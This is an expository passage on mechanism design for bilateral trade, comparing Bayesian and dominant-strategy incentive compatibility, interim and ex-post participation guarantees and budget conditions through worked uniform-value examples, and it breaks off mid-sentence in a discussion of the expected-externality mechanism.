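# Incentive and participation guarantees in two-sided trade: Bayesian or dominant-strategy, interim or ex-post

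## One seller, one buyer and two private values

Bilateral trade is the problem of arranging a sale between one seller and one buyer when neither knows what the object is worth to the other. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics in which theorists choose among possible rules for a market or negotiation by working out how self-interested people would behave under each. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, set out the model that most later work uses and proved that, when the traders cannot be sure a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary arrangement can bring about every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

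How much trade a designer must give up depends on the guarantees he wants to offer. An incentive guarantee ensures that a trader does best by reporting his true value, either on average over the other trader's possible reports or for every possible report. A participation guarantee protects a trader from loss, either on average or in every outcome. Economists and computer scientists work with different combinations of these guarantees, and some require giving up far more trade than others.

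### The model

The seller owns one indivisible object, which is worth s dollars to him and b dollars to the buyer. Each trader's value is called his or her type, and a pair (s, b) is called a profile. Neither trader observes the other's type, but both know the prior, the probability distribution it is drawn from. The two values are independent, so a trader learns nothing about the other's value from his or her own. Both traders are risk neutral, so they value a sure $10 the same as a coin toss that pays $20 or nothing.

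If they trade at price p, the seller gains p − s and the buyer gains b − p. These sum to b − s, the gains from trade, whatever the price. Without a sale, the gains are zero. If everyone could see both values, efficiency would require a sale whenever b exceeds s. Economists call the expected gains under that rule the first best.

The running example is the uniform example, in which s and b are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a buyer with value b, the seller's value is lower with probability b, and the difference then averages b/2, so the expected gains from trade are b²/2. Averaging b²/2 over all b from 0 to 1 gives a first best of 1/6. Multiplying Myerson and Satterthwaite's figures gives the same number, since the buyer's value is higher half of the time, and in those cases it is higher by 1/3 on average.

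Some papers measure efficiency by social welfare instead, meaning the value of the object to whoever ends up with it. The two measures rank mechanisms identically but can differ widely as percentages. *Approximating Gains from Trade in Two-sided Markets via Simple Mechanisms* (Brustle, Cai and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a buyer with value $5 and a seller with value $3. If they fail to trade, welfare is still $3, which is 60% of the maximum, but the gains from trade are zero. In the uniform example, the best possible welfare is 2/3, and welfare without trade is 1/2, which is 75% of the best possible. A mechanism that guarantees some fraction of the first-best gains also guarantees at least that fraction of the best possible welfare, but the reverse does not hold.

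### Why the second private value matters

Suppose everyone knows the buyer's value b, and only the seller's value s is private. Fixing the price at b then solves the problem. The seller accepts if s is below b, which is exactly when a sale is worthwhile, and he never has to report s. The buyer breaks even and the seller collects all the gains. If only the buyer's value is private, a price equal to the seller's known value works equally well.

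The price has to be fixed in this way, and the uninformed trader would not choose it herself. If a buyer with a known value of 1 can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer to a seller whose value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, her best price is 1/2. She then buys only half of the time, and the pair realise three quarters of the possible gains from trade. One-sided private information leads to lost gains when the uninformed side bargains for a share, but not by itself.

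When both values are private, the designer can use the same method on both sides at once. The traders report their values, and whenever b exceeds s, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. Each trader gains b − s, the entire gains from trade, and faces a price that their own report cannot change, so neither has any reason to lie. But someone has to supply the difference between the two prices. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, call this scheme the basic Groves mechanism and note that its expected deficit equals the expected gains from trade, so the uniform example requires an expected subsidy of 1/6 per encounter.

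Private values do not prevent efficient trade if the seller's highest possible value is no greater than the buyer's lowest. As Ausubel and colleagues point out, both traders will then accept any single price between those two numbers, so a sale always occurs. The difficulty arises when the ranges overlap and a sale may or may not be worthwhile.

### Honest reports and the revelation principle

Asking both traders for their values and splitting the difference, a natural proposal, can give them a reason to lie. Myerson's Nobel prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), shows this with a small example. The object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, each with probability one half. A mediator hears both reports and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the midpoint. Suppose the seller's true value is $0 and he expects the buyer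 to be honest. If he tells the truth, he sells at $10 or $50, for an expected profit of $30. He does better by claiming $80, because although he then sells only to the $100 buyer, the price is $90 and his expected profit is $45.

Game theorists predict what happens instead by looking for an equilibrium. A strategy is a rule that fixes a trader's action for each value he or she might have. Two strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if each maximises the trader's expected gain, given the other's strategy and the prior. In one equilibrium of Myerson's example, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. The $100 buyer then pays $90, since she would gain nothing by claiming $20, and the $20 buyer does not trade. In one of the two other equilibria, the $0 seller and the $100 buyer each lie with probability 0.6.

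There are too many possible bargaining games to search through the equilibria of each one, so theorists restrict themselves to direct mechanisms. In a direct mechanism, the seller and buyer separately and confidentially report their values, s and b. Three functions of these reports determine the outcome: x(s, b), the probability of trade; p_B(s, b), the buyer's expected payment; and p_S(s, b), the seller's expected receipt. If both report honestly, the buyer's expected gain is b·x(s, b) − p_B(s, b) and the seller's is p_S(s, b) − s·x(s, b).

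The revelation principle shows that this restriction loses nothing. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is a direct mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium and every pair of types gets the same outcome as in the original game. The mediator collects the two reported values, works out what each trader would have done in the original equilibrium, and carries out the result. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, he could also have gained in the original game by acting as if his value were different, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

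Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a game of sealed offers in which a sale takes place, at the midpoint, if the buyer's offer is at least the seller's. In the uniform example, one equilibrium has the seller ask 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bid 2b/3 + 1/12. The seller's ask can be checked against the buyer's bids, which are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller raises his ask, a, by a tiny amount e, he receives e/2 more on each sale he still makes, and those sales come from a range of bids of length 3/4 − a. He also loses the sales from a strip of bids of width e, each worth a − s to him. The two effects cancel when (3/4 − a)/2 = a − s, so a = 2s/3 + 1/4.

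The mediator now plays the game for both traders, using the values they report. A seller with value 0.2 and a buyer with value 0.8 would have offered about 0.38 and 0.62, so the mediator announces a sale at 0.50. In general, the equivalent direct mechanism has a sale whenever b exceeds s by at least 1/4, at the price (s + b + 1/2)/3. If the seller with value 0.2 reports 0.35, the only effect is that the mediator asks 0.48 for him. He could have asked 0.48 in the original game, but asking 0.38 was the better choice for him.

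The philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium later that decade. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) explained in its background paper for that year's economics prize that a researcher first finds the best direct mechanism, which is a well-defined mathematical task, and then translates it into a more realistic mechanism. The principle assumes a mediator who will keep to the announced rule even after hearing both values. It also applies only to the honest equilibrium, and a direct mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes.

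### Three moments for judging a promise

A trader can assess what a mechanism is worth to him at three stages. Ex ante, he does not yet know his own type. At the interim stage, he knows his own type but not the other trader's. Ex post, he knows both types.

Myerson's example shows how far the answers can differ. The following plan replaces split-the-difference. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer trade for certain at $50. The $0 seller and the $20 buyer trade with probability 5/6, at $20, and the $80 seller and the $100 buyer trade with probability 5/6, at $80. Honesty is now an equilibrium, but only barely, because the $0 seller expects $33.33 whether he tells the truth or claims $80. Ex ante, the plan is worth $16.67 to a seller who has yet to learn his type. At the interim stage, it is worth $33.33 to the $0 seller and nothing to the $80 seller. Ex post, the $0 seller makes $50 if the buyer's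 value is $100, and otherwise $20 or nothing.

In a second plan, the mixed pairs trade with probability only 1/2, at prices of $0 and $100. The $80 seller expects $5 and the $0 seller $25, an average of $15. Both traders would pick the first plan before learning their types, but a seller who already knows that his value is $80 would reasonably prefer the second.

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, made the distinction systematic by defining six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when welfare is evaluated and whether incentive constraints are taken into account. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied the related question of when the parties commit to a mechanism. In bilateral trade, the usual assumption is that traders know what the object is worth to them before they negotiate. An ex-ante guarantee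 then does little to secure their consent, so Myerson and Satterthwaite required that each type of each trader expect no loss at the interim stage. They stated that they did not require this ex post.

### Three budget conditions

The basic Groves mechanism achieves the first best with a subsidy from a third party. To rule out this subsidy, theorists impose one of three conditions, in descending order of strength.

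- Exact budget balance: p_B(s, b) = p_S(s, b) at every profile, so that the seller receives precisely what the buyer pays.
- No deficit: p_B(s, b) ≥ p_S(s, b) at every profile.
- Balance on average: the expected value of p_B is at least the expected value of p_S, with the average taken over all profiles.

Many authors assume exact balance without comment, since in an ordinary sale the buyer pays the seller. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, object that the problem does not require it. If the concern is that no one will subsidise the trade, it is enough to rule out a deficit. The buyer may then pay more than the seller receives. From the traders' point of view the difference is burned money, and it should be subtracted from the gains from trade to find what they keep.

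Balance on average permits a deficit at some profiles if surpluses at others cover it. This requires someone who can carry the imbalance from one encounter to the next, and Ausubel and colleagues justify it by assuming a risk-neutral mediator or financier. That assumption seems reasonable for a platform that handles thousands of sales, but it is hard to justify for two people haggling over a used piano. The choice between average and exact balance matters a great deal with dominant strategies. It doesn't matter with Bayesian incentives and interim participation, because Brustle and colleagues show how to rearrange the payments so that a budget that balances on average balances exactly, with the same trades.

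The usual benchmark for what is attainable is the second best. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the largest expected gains from trade that any mechanism can reach under Bayesian incentives, interim participation and budget balance on average, the weakest of the budget conditions above.

### The four guarantees

Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) means that reporting truthfully maximises each trader's expected gain when the other trader does the same. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) means that reporting truthfully is a best reply to every report the other trader could make. Interim individual rationality (interim IR) means that a trader who knows only his or her own value expects no loss from taking part. Ex-post individual rationality (ex-post IR) means that neither trader loses, whatever the two values are.

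Myerson's plan with the 5/6 chance of trade offers an ex-post participation guarantee without a dominant-strategy incentive guarantee. No one ever trades at a loss, and the budget balances exactly. But the traders' incentive to be honest depends on their not knowing each other's reports. If the $0 seller knew the buyer had reported $100, he would claim $80 and expect 5/6 of $80, or $66.67, instead of the $50 he would get by telling the truth.

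## Bayesian and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility

Written as inequalities, BIC and DSIC determine which trades a mechanism can arrange and most of what it can charge for them.

### The definitions as inequalities

Under DSIC, the buyer must gain at least as much from the truth as from any other report b′, whatever the seller reports. For all b, b′ and s:

b·x(s, b) − p_B(s, b) ≥ b·x(s, b′) − p_B(s, b′)

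The seller's condition has the same form. For all s, s′ and b:

p_S(s, b) − s·x(s, b) ≥ p_S(s′, b) − s·x(s′, b)

The buyer's true value b appears on both sides of her inequality because a false report changes the mechanism's outcome but not the object's value to her.

BIC makes the same comparison after averaging over the other trader's value. Let X_B(b) be the probability that a buyer who reports b gets the object, averaged over the seller's possible values, and let P_B(b) be her average payment. Define X_S(s) and P_S(s) for the seller in the same way. BIC then requires, for every true value and every lie:

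b·X_B(b) − P_B(b) ≥ b·X_B(b′) − P_B(b′)

P_S(s) − s·X_S(s) ≥ P_S(s′) − s·X_S(s′)

These averages depend on the prior and on the assumption that the other trader is honest, while the DSIC inequalities involve neither. If each trader has ten possible values, BIC places 90 inequalities on the buyer, one for each combination of a true value and a lie, while DSIC places 900. Averaging the DSIC inequalities over s gives the BIC ones, so every DSIC mechanism is also BIC. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information* compared the two approaches early on, first without modeling people's beliefs and then with them.

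Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, point out that a dominant strategy, as defined here, differs slightly from what game theorists call a weakly dominant one, because honesty never has to be strictly better than a lie. For example, if the price is fixed at 1/2, a buyer with value 0.8 does equally well by reporting 0.7.

Some economists prefer to speak of ex-post incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be a best reply at every profile of types when the other trader is honest. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016) note in *Optimal robust bilateral trade* that this is the same condition as DSIC when each trader knows his or her own value. In that case, the seller's report affects the buyer only through the terms it gives her, so its truth does not matter to her. For the buyer, the two conditions differ only if the seller knows something that affects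 the object's value to her.

### Which trades each condition permits

Take two possible buyers, one with value b and one with a lower value b′, and write U_B for a buyer's expected gain from honesty. If the higher buyer claims to be the lower one, she gets the lower buyer's gain plus an extra b − b′ whenever she trades. BIC requires that this not tempt her:

U_B(b) ≥ U_B(b′) + (b − b′)·X_B(b′)

The lower buyer must not want to imitate the higher one either, so U_B(b′) ≥ U_B(b) − (b − b′)·X_B(b). Putting the two together gives:

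(b − b′)·X_B(b′) ≤ U_B(b) − U_B(b′) ≤ (b − b′)·X_B(b)

It follows that X_B(b′) is at most X_B(b). A buyer who values the object more must get it at least as often, on average over the seller's values. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in the same way that a seller who values the object more cannot sell it more often, on average over the buyer's values.

Under DSIC, the same steps apply with the seller's report held fixed. For each s, x(s, b) must not fall as b rises, and for each b, it must not rise as s rises.

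An artificial example shows that a rule can be BIC without being dominant-strategy incentive compatible. Suppose the object is worth $0 or $1 to the seller and $2 or $3 to the buyer, all equally likely and independent. The $0 seller trades only with the $2 buyer, and the $1 seller only with the $3 buyer, always at $1.50. Whatever a trader reports, he or she trades half of the time at $1.50, so nobody gains by lying and the rule is BIC. But if the $3 buyer knew that the seller's value was $0, she would claim $2 in order to trade. Changing the payments cannot fix this. To keep the $3 buyer honest when the seller's value is $0, the mechanism would have to charge at least $3 more for reporting $2 than for reporting $3, and the $2 buyer would then lie to avoid the charge.

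### What the trades imply about payments

Dividing the double inequality by b − b′ and letting b′ approach b shows that the buyer's expected gain rises with her value at the rate X_B(b). When values lie between 0 and 1, adding up these increases gives the following formulas under BIC:

U_B(b) = U_B(0) + ∫₀ᵇ X_B(t) dt

U_S(s) = U_S(1) + ∫ₛ¹ X_S(t) dt

Under DSIC, a matching pair of formulas applies at every single profile, with lower-case u for a trader's gain there:

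u_B(s, b) = u_B(s, 0) + ∫₀ᵇ x(s, t) dt

u_S(s, b) = u_S(1, b) + ∫ₛ¹ x(t, b) dt

The integrals are information rents, the gains a mechanism must leave to buyers with high values and sellers with low values so that they don't pretend to be less eager to trade.

These formulas and monotonicity are together necessary and sufficient for incentive compatibility. Under BIC, a buyer with value b gains the integral of X_B(t) − X_B(b′) from b′ to b by reporting b instead of b′. If X_B never decreases, this gain cannot be negative, whether b′ is above or below b. The same argument applies to the seller, and to DSIC for each fixed report by the other trader.

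Once the designer has chosen the trades, BIC therefore fixes each trader's average payment at every value, apart from one constant per trader. Payments at individual profiles can still vary as long as these averages don't change, and a designer can use this freedom to make the buyer's payment equal the seller's receipt. DSIC removes most of this freedom because it fixes the buyer's payment at every profile, apart from an amount that depends only on the seller's report.

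If the mechanism never uses lotteries, the DSIC formula reduces to a pricing rule. Hold the seller's report fixed, and suppose the buyer gets the object whenever her value is above some threshold. When she buys, her information rent is her value minus the threshold. If a buyer who doesn't trade pays nothing, a buyer who does must pay the threshold, which is the lowest value she could have reported and still bought. By the same reasoning, a seller who trades receives the highest value he could have reported and still sold.

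Myerson and Satterthwaite used such payments for a profit-maximising broker. In the uniform example, the broker arranges a sale when b is at least s + 1/2, charges the buyer s + 1/2 and pays the seller b − 1/2. If s is 0.1 and b is 0.8, the buyer pays 0.6, the seller receives 0.3 and the broker keeps 0.3. Myerson and Satterthwaite required only BIC, but this mechanism is DSIC. The seller's report does not affect the price he gets if he sells, so overstating his value can only lose him profitable sales, and understating it can only add sales at prices below his value.

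### The split-the-difference auction

The direct form of Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game is the standard example of a mechanism that is BIC but not DSIC. In the linear equilibrium of the uniform example, the seller's ask of 2s/3 + 1/4 is a best reply to the buyer's bid of 2b/3 + 1/12. We still need to check that the buyer's bid is a best reply to the seller's ask.

The seller's asks run evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. Suppose the buyer bids 1/4 + w. She buys with probability 3w/2, and the asks she beats average 1/4 + w/2. Splitting the difference between bid and ask, she pays 1/4 + 3w/4 on average, so her expected gain is:

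(3w/2)·(b − 1/4 − 3w/4)

This is a parabola that peaks at w = (2/3)(b − 1/4), which corresponds to a bid of 2b/3 + 1/12. Because there is only one peak, this bid is better than large deviations as well as small ones. A bid above 11/12 would only raise the price, since 11/12 already beats every ask. A buyer with a value below 1/4 cannot gain from any bid, and her equilibrium bid never wins.

In the equivalent direct mechanism, trade occurs at price (b + s)/3 + 1/6 whenever b ≥ s + 1/4. An honest buyer with a value above 1/4 trades with probability b − 1/4, so her expected gain is (b − 1/4)²/2 by the integral formula. Substituting the best w into the parabola gives the same amount. An honest seller with a value below 3/4 has an expected gain of (3/4 − s)²/2. Honesty is an equilibrium, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in this example no BIC mechanism with interim IR and no subsidy produces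 larger expected total gains from trade.

The mechanism is not DSIC. If a buyer with value 1 is sure that the seller's value is 0, she pays 1/2 by telling the truth, but she can report 1/4 and still get the object for 1/4. In general, a buyer who knows s does best to report s + 1/4. She then pays 2s/3 + 1/4, which is the seller's asking price in the original auction.

The lie hurts the buyer if she is wrong about the seller's value. If that value is 1/2, an honest report would have led to a sale at 2/3, with a gain of 1/3 for her and 1/6 for the seller. Her report of 1/4 prevents the sale, and they lose the combined gain of 1/2. Under the uniform prior, a report of 1/4 almost never leads to a sale, while honesty earns her 9/32 on average, so the risk of losing the sale deters her from lying.

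A milder error about the prior also removes the incentive to report truthfully. Suppose the buyer with value 1 believes that the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1/2. She expects any report of at least 3/4 to guarantee a sale, so she can report 3/4 instead of 1 and lower the price by 1/12. If the seller's value is actually uniform between 0 and 1, this misreport reduces her chance of buying from 3/4 to 1/2. In *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) make the general objection that the performance of BIC mechanisms can deteriorate significantly if even one participant is slightly wrong about a distribution.

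The trades satisfy the DSIC requirement because raising b or lowering s never prevents a sale, but the payments violate it. If the buyer pays her threshold, s + 1/4, and the seller receives his, b − 1/4, the mechanism becomes DSIC with the same trades. However, these amounts are equal only when b − s is exactly 1/2. With b = 1 and s = 0, the buyer pays 1/4 and the seller receives 3/4, so someone else has to supply the remaining 1/2. In *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, Whitmeyer (2026) works out when a designer can always replace a BIC mechanism with a DSIC one that leaves every type's expected gain unchanged. The condition holds when a single number describes each trader's type, as it does here.

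BIC also relies on the traders expecting each other to play the intended equilibrium, and the original auction has many equilibria. In another equilibrium, the seller asks 1/2 if his value is below 1/2 and otherwise asks 1, while the buyer bids 1/2 if her value is above 1/2 and otherwise bids 0. The auction then works like a fixed price of 1/2. The same construction works at other prices, but at prices near 0 or 1 hardly anyone trades. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two uncountable families of equilibria for uniform priors, with efficiency ranging from the second best down to zero.

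The paper described this as discouraging for practical use, unless bargainers happen to use linear strategies. The eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* provide some evidence that they do. Subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their behaviour was qualitatively consistent with the linear equilibrium.

### Dominant strategies for one trader only

A mechanism can give one trader a dominant strategy and the other only a Bayesian incentive. Dobzinski and Shaulker call such mechanisms one-sided and show that, without lotteries, they all amount to take-it-or-leave-it offers. Suppose the seller has the dominant strategy. For a given buyer report, the price cannot vary with the seller's report, because he would then choose the report that produced a sale at the best price for him. So each buyer report comes with a single price, which the seller can only accept or refuse.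 By choosing what to report, the buyer in effect chooses an offer from a list that the designer has approved.

In the uniform example, with every offer allowed, a buyer with value b who offers q buys with probability q and expects to gain (b − q)q, so her best offer is b/2. In the equivalent direct mechanism, they trade at price b/2 whenever the seller's value s is at most b/2. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the seller, but whether it is best for the buyer depends on what she believes about the seller's value. If her value is 1 and she learns that his is 0.3, she will report 0.6 and pay 0.3 instead of 0.5.

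Traders need to know less in these mechanisms than in BIC mechanisms in general. The buyer has to know the seller's distribution, but neither trader has to know the buyer's. The designer uses the buyer's distribution only to draw up the list of offers. If the list contains a single price, both traders have dominant strategies. Dobzinski and Shaulker study lists that exclude low offers, because a buyer who is free to bid low will risk losing worthwhile trades to get a better price. They compare this with the travel site Priceline's "Name Your Own Price" service, which rejected bids for hotels and flights below an internal minimum. Such a minimum raises the welfare the designer can guarantee.

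### Honesty on average over a lottery

When the mechanism uses chance, DSIC has a weaker and a stronger version. The inequalities above express the weaker one, because they treat x as a probability and the payments as expected amounts, so honesty is optimal on average over the mechanism's lottery. The stronger version requires honesty to be optimal for every trader whatever the lottery's outcome.

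Čopič and Ponsatí give an example where the two readings diverge. When b exceeds s, a sale takes place with probability b − s, at the midpoint (s + b)/2. If the seller reports s′ instead of s, his expected gain is:

(b − s′)·((s′ + b)/2 − s)

As a function of s′, this is a parabola that peaks at s′ = s for every buyer report b. A higher s′ raises the price but lowers the chance of a sale, and the two effects cancel at the margin when the seller reports truthfully. The mechanism is therefore DSIC in expectation over the lottery.

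Suppose the mechanism runs the lottery by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and a sale takes place if the number is below b − s. Take s = 0.2, b = 0.8 and a draw of 0.1. A seller who reports honestly sells at 0.5. If he had known the draw, he could have reported just under 0.7 and sold at nearly 0.75.

A different lottery produces the same expected gains without this problem. The mechanism draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1, and the traders exchange the object at that price if both accept it. With the same two values, the price falls between 0.2 and 0.8 with probability 0.6 and averages 0.5 when it does, so the seller's expected gain is 0.18 under either mechanism. Under this one, honesty is optimal at every price the lottery might produce. For risk-neutral traders, this difference matters only if they might learn the draw in advance. A risk-averse trader could have a reason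 to lie under the midpoint version even if he learned nothing.

### The argument from unknown beliefs

Economists have several practical reasons for wanting DSIC. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana mention that it saves people the effort of forming beliefs about each other, reduces the damage from cognitive errors and protects less sophisticated participants from exploitation. They also acknowledge that it often restricts the designer so severely that welfare suffers. The main theoretical argument for DSIC concerns what the designer can know.

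The argument's first premise is that the honest equilibrium of a BIC mechanism depends on what the traders believe about each other, and the split-the-difference auction is a clear example.

The second premise is that a designer usually does not know those beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, trace this concern to Robert Wilson. He argued in the 1980s that game theory has a sound basis when it analyses trading rules that everyone does know, and a weaker one when it assumes that everyone also knows each other's probability assessments. He wanted trading rules to be "belief-free". In the standard model, a trader's belief about the other is the prior, which rules out a buyer who has heard a rumour about the seller. When Hanming Fang and Morris allowed bidders in an auction to receive a noisy signal of a rival's value, first-price and second-price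 auctions no longer raised the same revenue, as they do in the standard model.

The third premise is that the designer should therefore insist on honesty under every belief the traders might hold. With private values, this is equivalent to DSIC. A report that is best for the buyer against every possible seller value is also best on average, whatever weights she attaches to those values. Conversely, if a mechanism gives the buyer a profitable lie when the seller's value is s, she will tell that lie if she is certain, or almost certain, that the value is s. So any mechanism that violates DSIC fails BIC under some belief.

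The argument goes back to Ledyard's *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (1978), which responded to results suggesting that almost no procedure for group decisions could be efficient and also give individuals a reason to be honest. Assuming that people know only a prior about each other offered a way around these results, but the equivalence implies that this assumption doesn't help a designer who doesn't know the prior.

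A designer could also ask the traders about their beliefs, not just their values, and tailor the payments to the answers. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, studied this using type spaces, which describe everything the participants might know and believe, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. If nothing restricts the payments, the designer can implement an outcome on every type space only if he can also implement it with ex-post incentives, which with private values means dominant strategies. They found that this result can fail if the budget must balance. Čopič and Ponsatí note that it always holds with two agents, so the exception does not apply to bilateral trade.

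The argument is valid, but its third premise is questionable. A designer who cares about gains from trade has no reason to value honesty for its own sake. A mechanism in which some traders lie under some beliefs may produce more trade, under every belief the designer considers plausible, than one in which nobody ever lies.

### When traders can pay for information

Carroll (2019), in *Information Games and Robust Trading Mechanisms*, tests the case for DSIC by letting traders spend money on information before they trade. They might investigate each other, pay to keep a secret or disclose evidence. With dominant strategies, none of this can affect how a trader behaves in the mechanism, so traders have no reason to spend money on it. As evidence that the concern about such spending is real, Carroll notes that parents in Boston gathered information about other families' school choices, and that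 England moved away from a similar admissions system partly because it forced parents to play an "admissions game".

Carroll judges a mechanism by its worst case over all such information games, after subtracting what the traders spend. In his model, each trader has two possible values for the object. In one example, it is worth $1 or $3 to the seller and $2 or $5 to the buyer, so a sale is worthwhile unless the seller's value is $3 and the buyer's is $2.

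A DSIC mechanism in which nobody ever loses cannot guarantee all of these sales. When the $5 buyer faces the $1 seller, she could claim a value of $2. If that claim guaranteed a sale, she would have to gain at least $3 from being honest. The $1 seller could claim $3, and if that also guaranteed a sale, he would have to gain at least $2 from being honest. Together they would need $5, but a sale between them creates only $4. The designer therefore has to make one of the other sales uncertain. He can arrange a sale between the $3 seller and the $5 buyer only half of the time, or between the $1 seller and the $2 buyer only two thirds of the time.

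In the alternative, which Carroll calls a flexible-price mechanism, the seller offers either $2 or $3, and the buyer accepts or refuses. This is one-sided in Dobzinski and Shaulker's sense. The buyer has a dominant strategy, but the $1 seller would like to know whether the buyer would accept $3, so the traders may waste money on information. Carroll shows that this waste is limited. The $5 buyer can ignore all information and accept any offer, which earns her at least $2. The $1 seller can spend nothing and always ask $2, which earns him $1.

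Which mechanism guarantees more depends on the probabilities, as Carroll's formulas show when applied to these values:

| Chance that the buyer's value is $5 | Chance that the seller's value is $1 | Gains if every worthwhile sale took place | Best DSIC guarantee | Flexible-price guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/4 | $0.475 | $0.40 | $0.45 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | $1.75 | $1.67 | $1.50 |

With these values, the flexible price is better than the best DSIC mechanism when the probability of a $5 buyer is below 1/4 and the probability of a $1 seller is below 1/2. A DSIC mechanism then has to ration a large share of the worthwhile sales. Carroll proves that no mechanism of any kind can guarantee more than the flexible price in this region, or more than the best DSIC mechanism outside it.

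In the worst case, the traders must pay to prevent the release of information that would hurt them in the mechanism, which is a form of extortion. But information can also help. If one trader learned the other's value for free, the designer could let that trader make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and every worthwhile sale would take place. And if the traders had no way to learn about each other, some BIC mechanism would always beat the best DSIC one. In Carroll's model, then, the case for dominant strategies comes entirely from the cost of information games, and for some probabilities that cost is too small to justify using dominant strategies.

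This conclusion depends on Carroll's assumption that traders share a correct prior and correctly foresee what the information game will cost them. Bergemann and Morris do not make this assumption. Carroll points out that without it, a trader might expect to learn the other's value for free and then have to pay a million dollars for it. Any mechanism without dominant strategies could then lead to unlimited losses, so the designer would have to use DSIC whatever the probabilities.

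## Ex-ante, interim and ex-post individual rationality

A trader who stays out of a mechanism gains nothing, so a participation guarantee requires his gain from taking part to be at least zero. The ex-ante, interim and ex-post guarantees differ in what they average this gain over.

### Three inequalities

When both traders are honest, the buyer gains u_B(s, b) at each profile. Averaging over the seller's values gives U_B(b), which is what a buyer with value b expects. Averaging again, over her own values, gives E[U_B(b)], which is what she expects before she learns b. The seller's gains work the same way. The three guarantees are:

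- Ex-ante individual rationality (ex-ante IR): E[U_B(b)] ≥ 0 and E[U_S(s)] ≥ 0.
- Interim IR: U_B(b) ≥ 0 for every b, and U_S(s) ≥ 0 for every s.
- Ex-post IR: u_B(s, b) ≥ 0 and u_S(s, b) ≥ 0 for every s and b.

A trader's interim expected gain is an average of their ex-post gains, and their ex-ante expected gain is an average of their interim expected gains. An average of numbers that are all at least zero is at least zero, so ex-post IR implies interim IR, and interim IR implies ex-ante IR. With two traders who each have ten possible values, ex-ante IR requires one inequality per trader, interim IR requires ten, and ex-post IR requires a hundred.

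The names have changed over time. In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, called the ex-post condition strong individual rationality and the interim condition weak individual rationality. They doubted that an efficient BIC mechanism with a balanced budget could satisfy the strong condition except in rather peculiar cases, and found it difficult even to conjecture whether one could satisfy the weak condition.

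Incentive compatibility reduces the number of IR constraints to check. Under BIC, a buyer with a higher value never expects a smaller gain, and a seller with a higher value never expects a larger one, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to check interim IR for the lowest-value buyer and the highest-value seller. Under DSIC, the same holds for each fixed report by the other trader, so for ex-post IR we only have to check the lowest-value buyer against every seller and the highest-value seller against every buyer. BIC alone doesn't reduce the ex-post IR constraints in this way, because a higher-value buyer can gain less than a lower-value buyer against a particular seller.

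### When the traders commit

The right guarantee depends on when the traders can still refuse. Suppose two companies sign a contract in January about a machine that one of them owns, and neither will know until June how much it needs the machine. Ex-ante IR is enough to make both sign, but the contract has to bind them in June, when one may have learned that it can expect to lose. Courts sometimes release a party whose circumstances have changed drastically. If the companies can count on this, the contract has to satisfy interim IR as well.

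Interim IR fits two people who already know their own values when they meet, such as the owner of a used piano and someone who wants one. Each decides whether to take part without knowing the other's value. Once they agree, someone must be able to enforce the result, because one of them may end up with a loss.

If nobody can enforce the result, or if the rules let either trader walk away once the terms are known, the mechanism needs ex-post IR. The right to walk away also creates new ways to lie, because a trader can misreport and then leave if he dislikes the result. Even when traders cannot leave, a designer may want ex-post IR so that nobody regrets taking part. In *On Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Ex Post Individual Rationality*, Galavotti, Muto and Oyama (2008) give this reason for studying the condition.

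An intermediary may also want to leave. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) considers traders who meet repeatedly, and adds a budget condition that is stronger than balance on average but weaker than exact balance. The condition requires that the intermediary still have a reason to continue after any history of trades. The paper interprets this as a participation constraint for the designer.

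### Efficient trade for traders who commit early

The mechanism that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* can satisfy ex-ante IR while violating interim IR. Economists call it the expected-externality mechanism because it pays each participant the benefit that the others can expect, given his or her report. The other participants finance this payment.

In the uniform example, the object changes hands when b exceeds s. If the buyer reports b, the seller keeps the object when his value is above b, which is worth (1 − b²)/2 to him on average, and he pays her that amount. If the seller reports s, the buyer gets the object when her value is above s, which is worth (1 − s²)/2 to her on average, and she pays him that amount. The buyer's net payment is therefore (b² − s²)/2, whether or not a sale takes place.

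These payments average zero, so the seller gives up the object half of the time and gets nothing for it on average. He loses 1/6 ex ante, while the buyer gains 1/3. A fixed fee from the buyer to the seller corrects this without affecting anyone's incentives, since neither report can change it. Any fee between 1/6 and 1/3 satisfies ex-ante IR for both. With a fee of 1/4, the buyer always pays:

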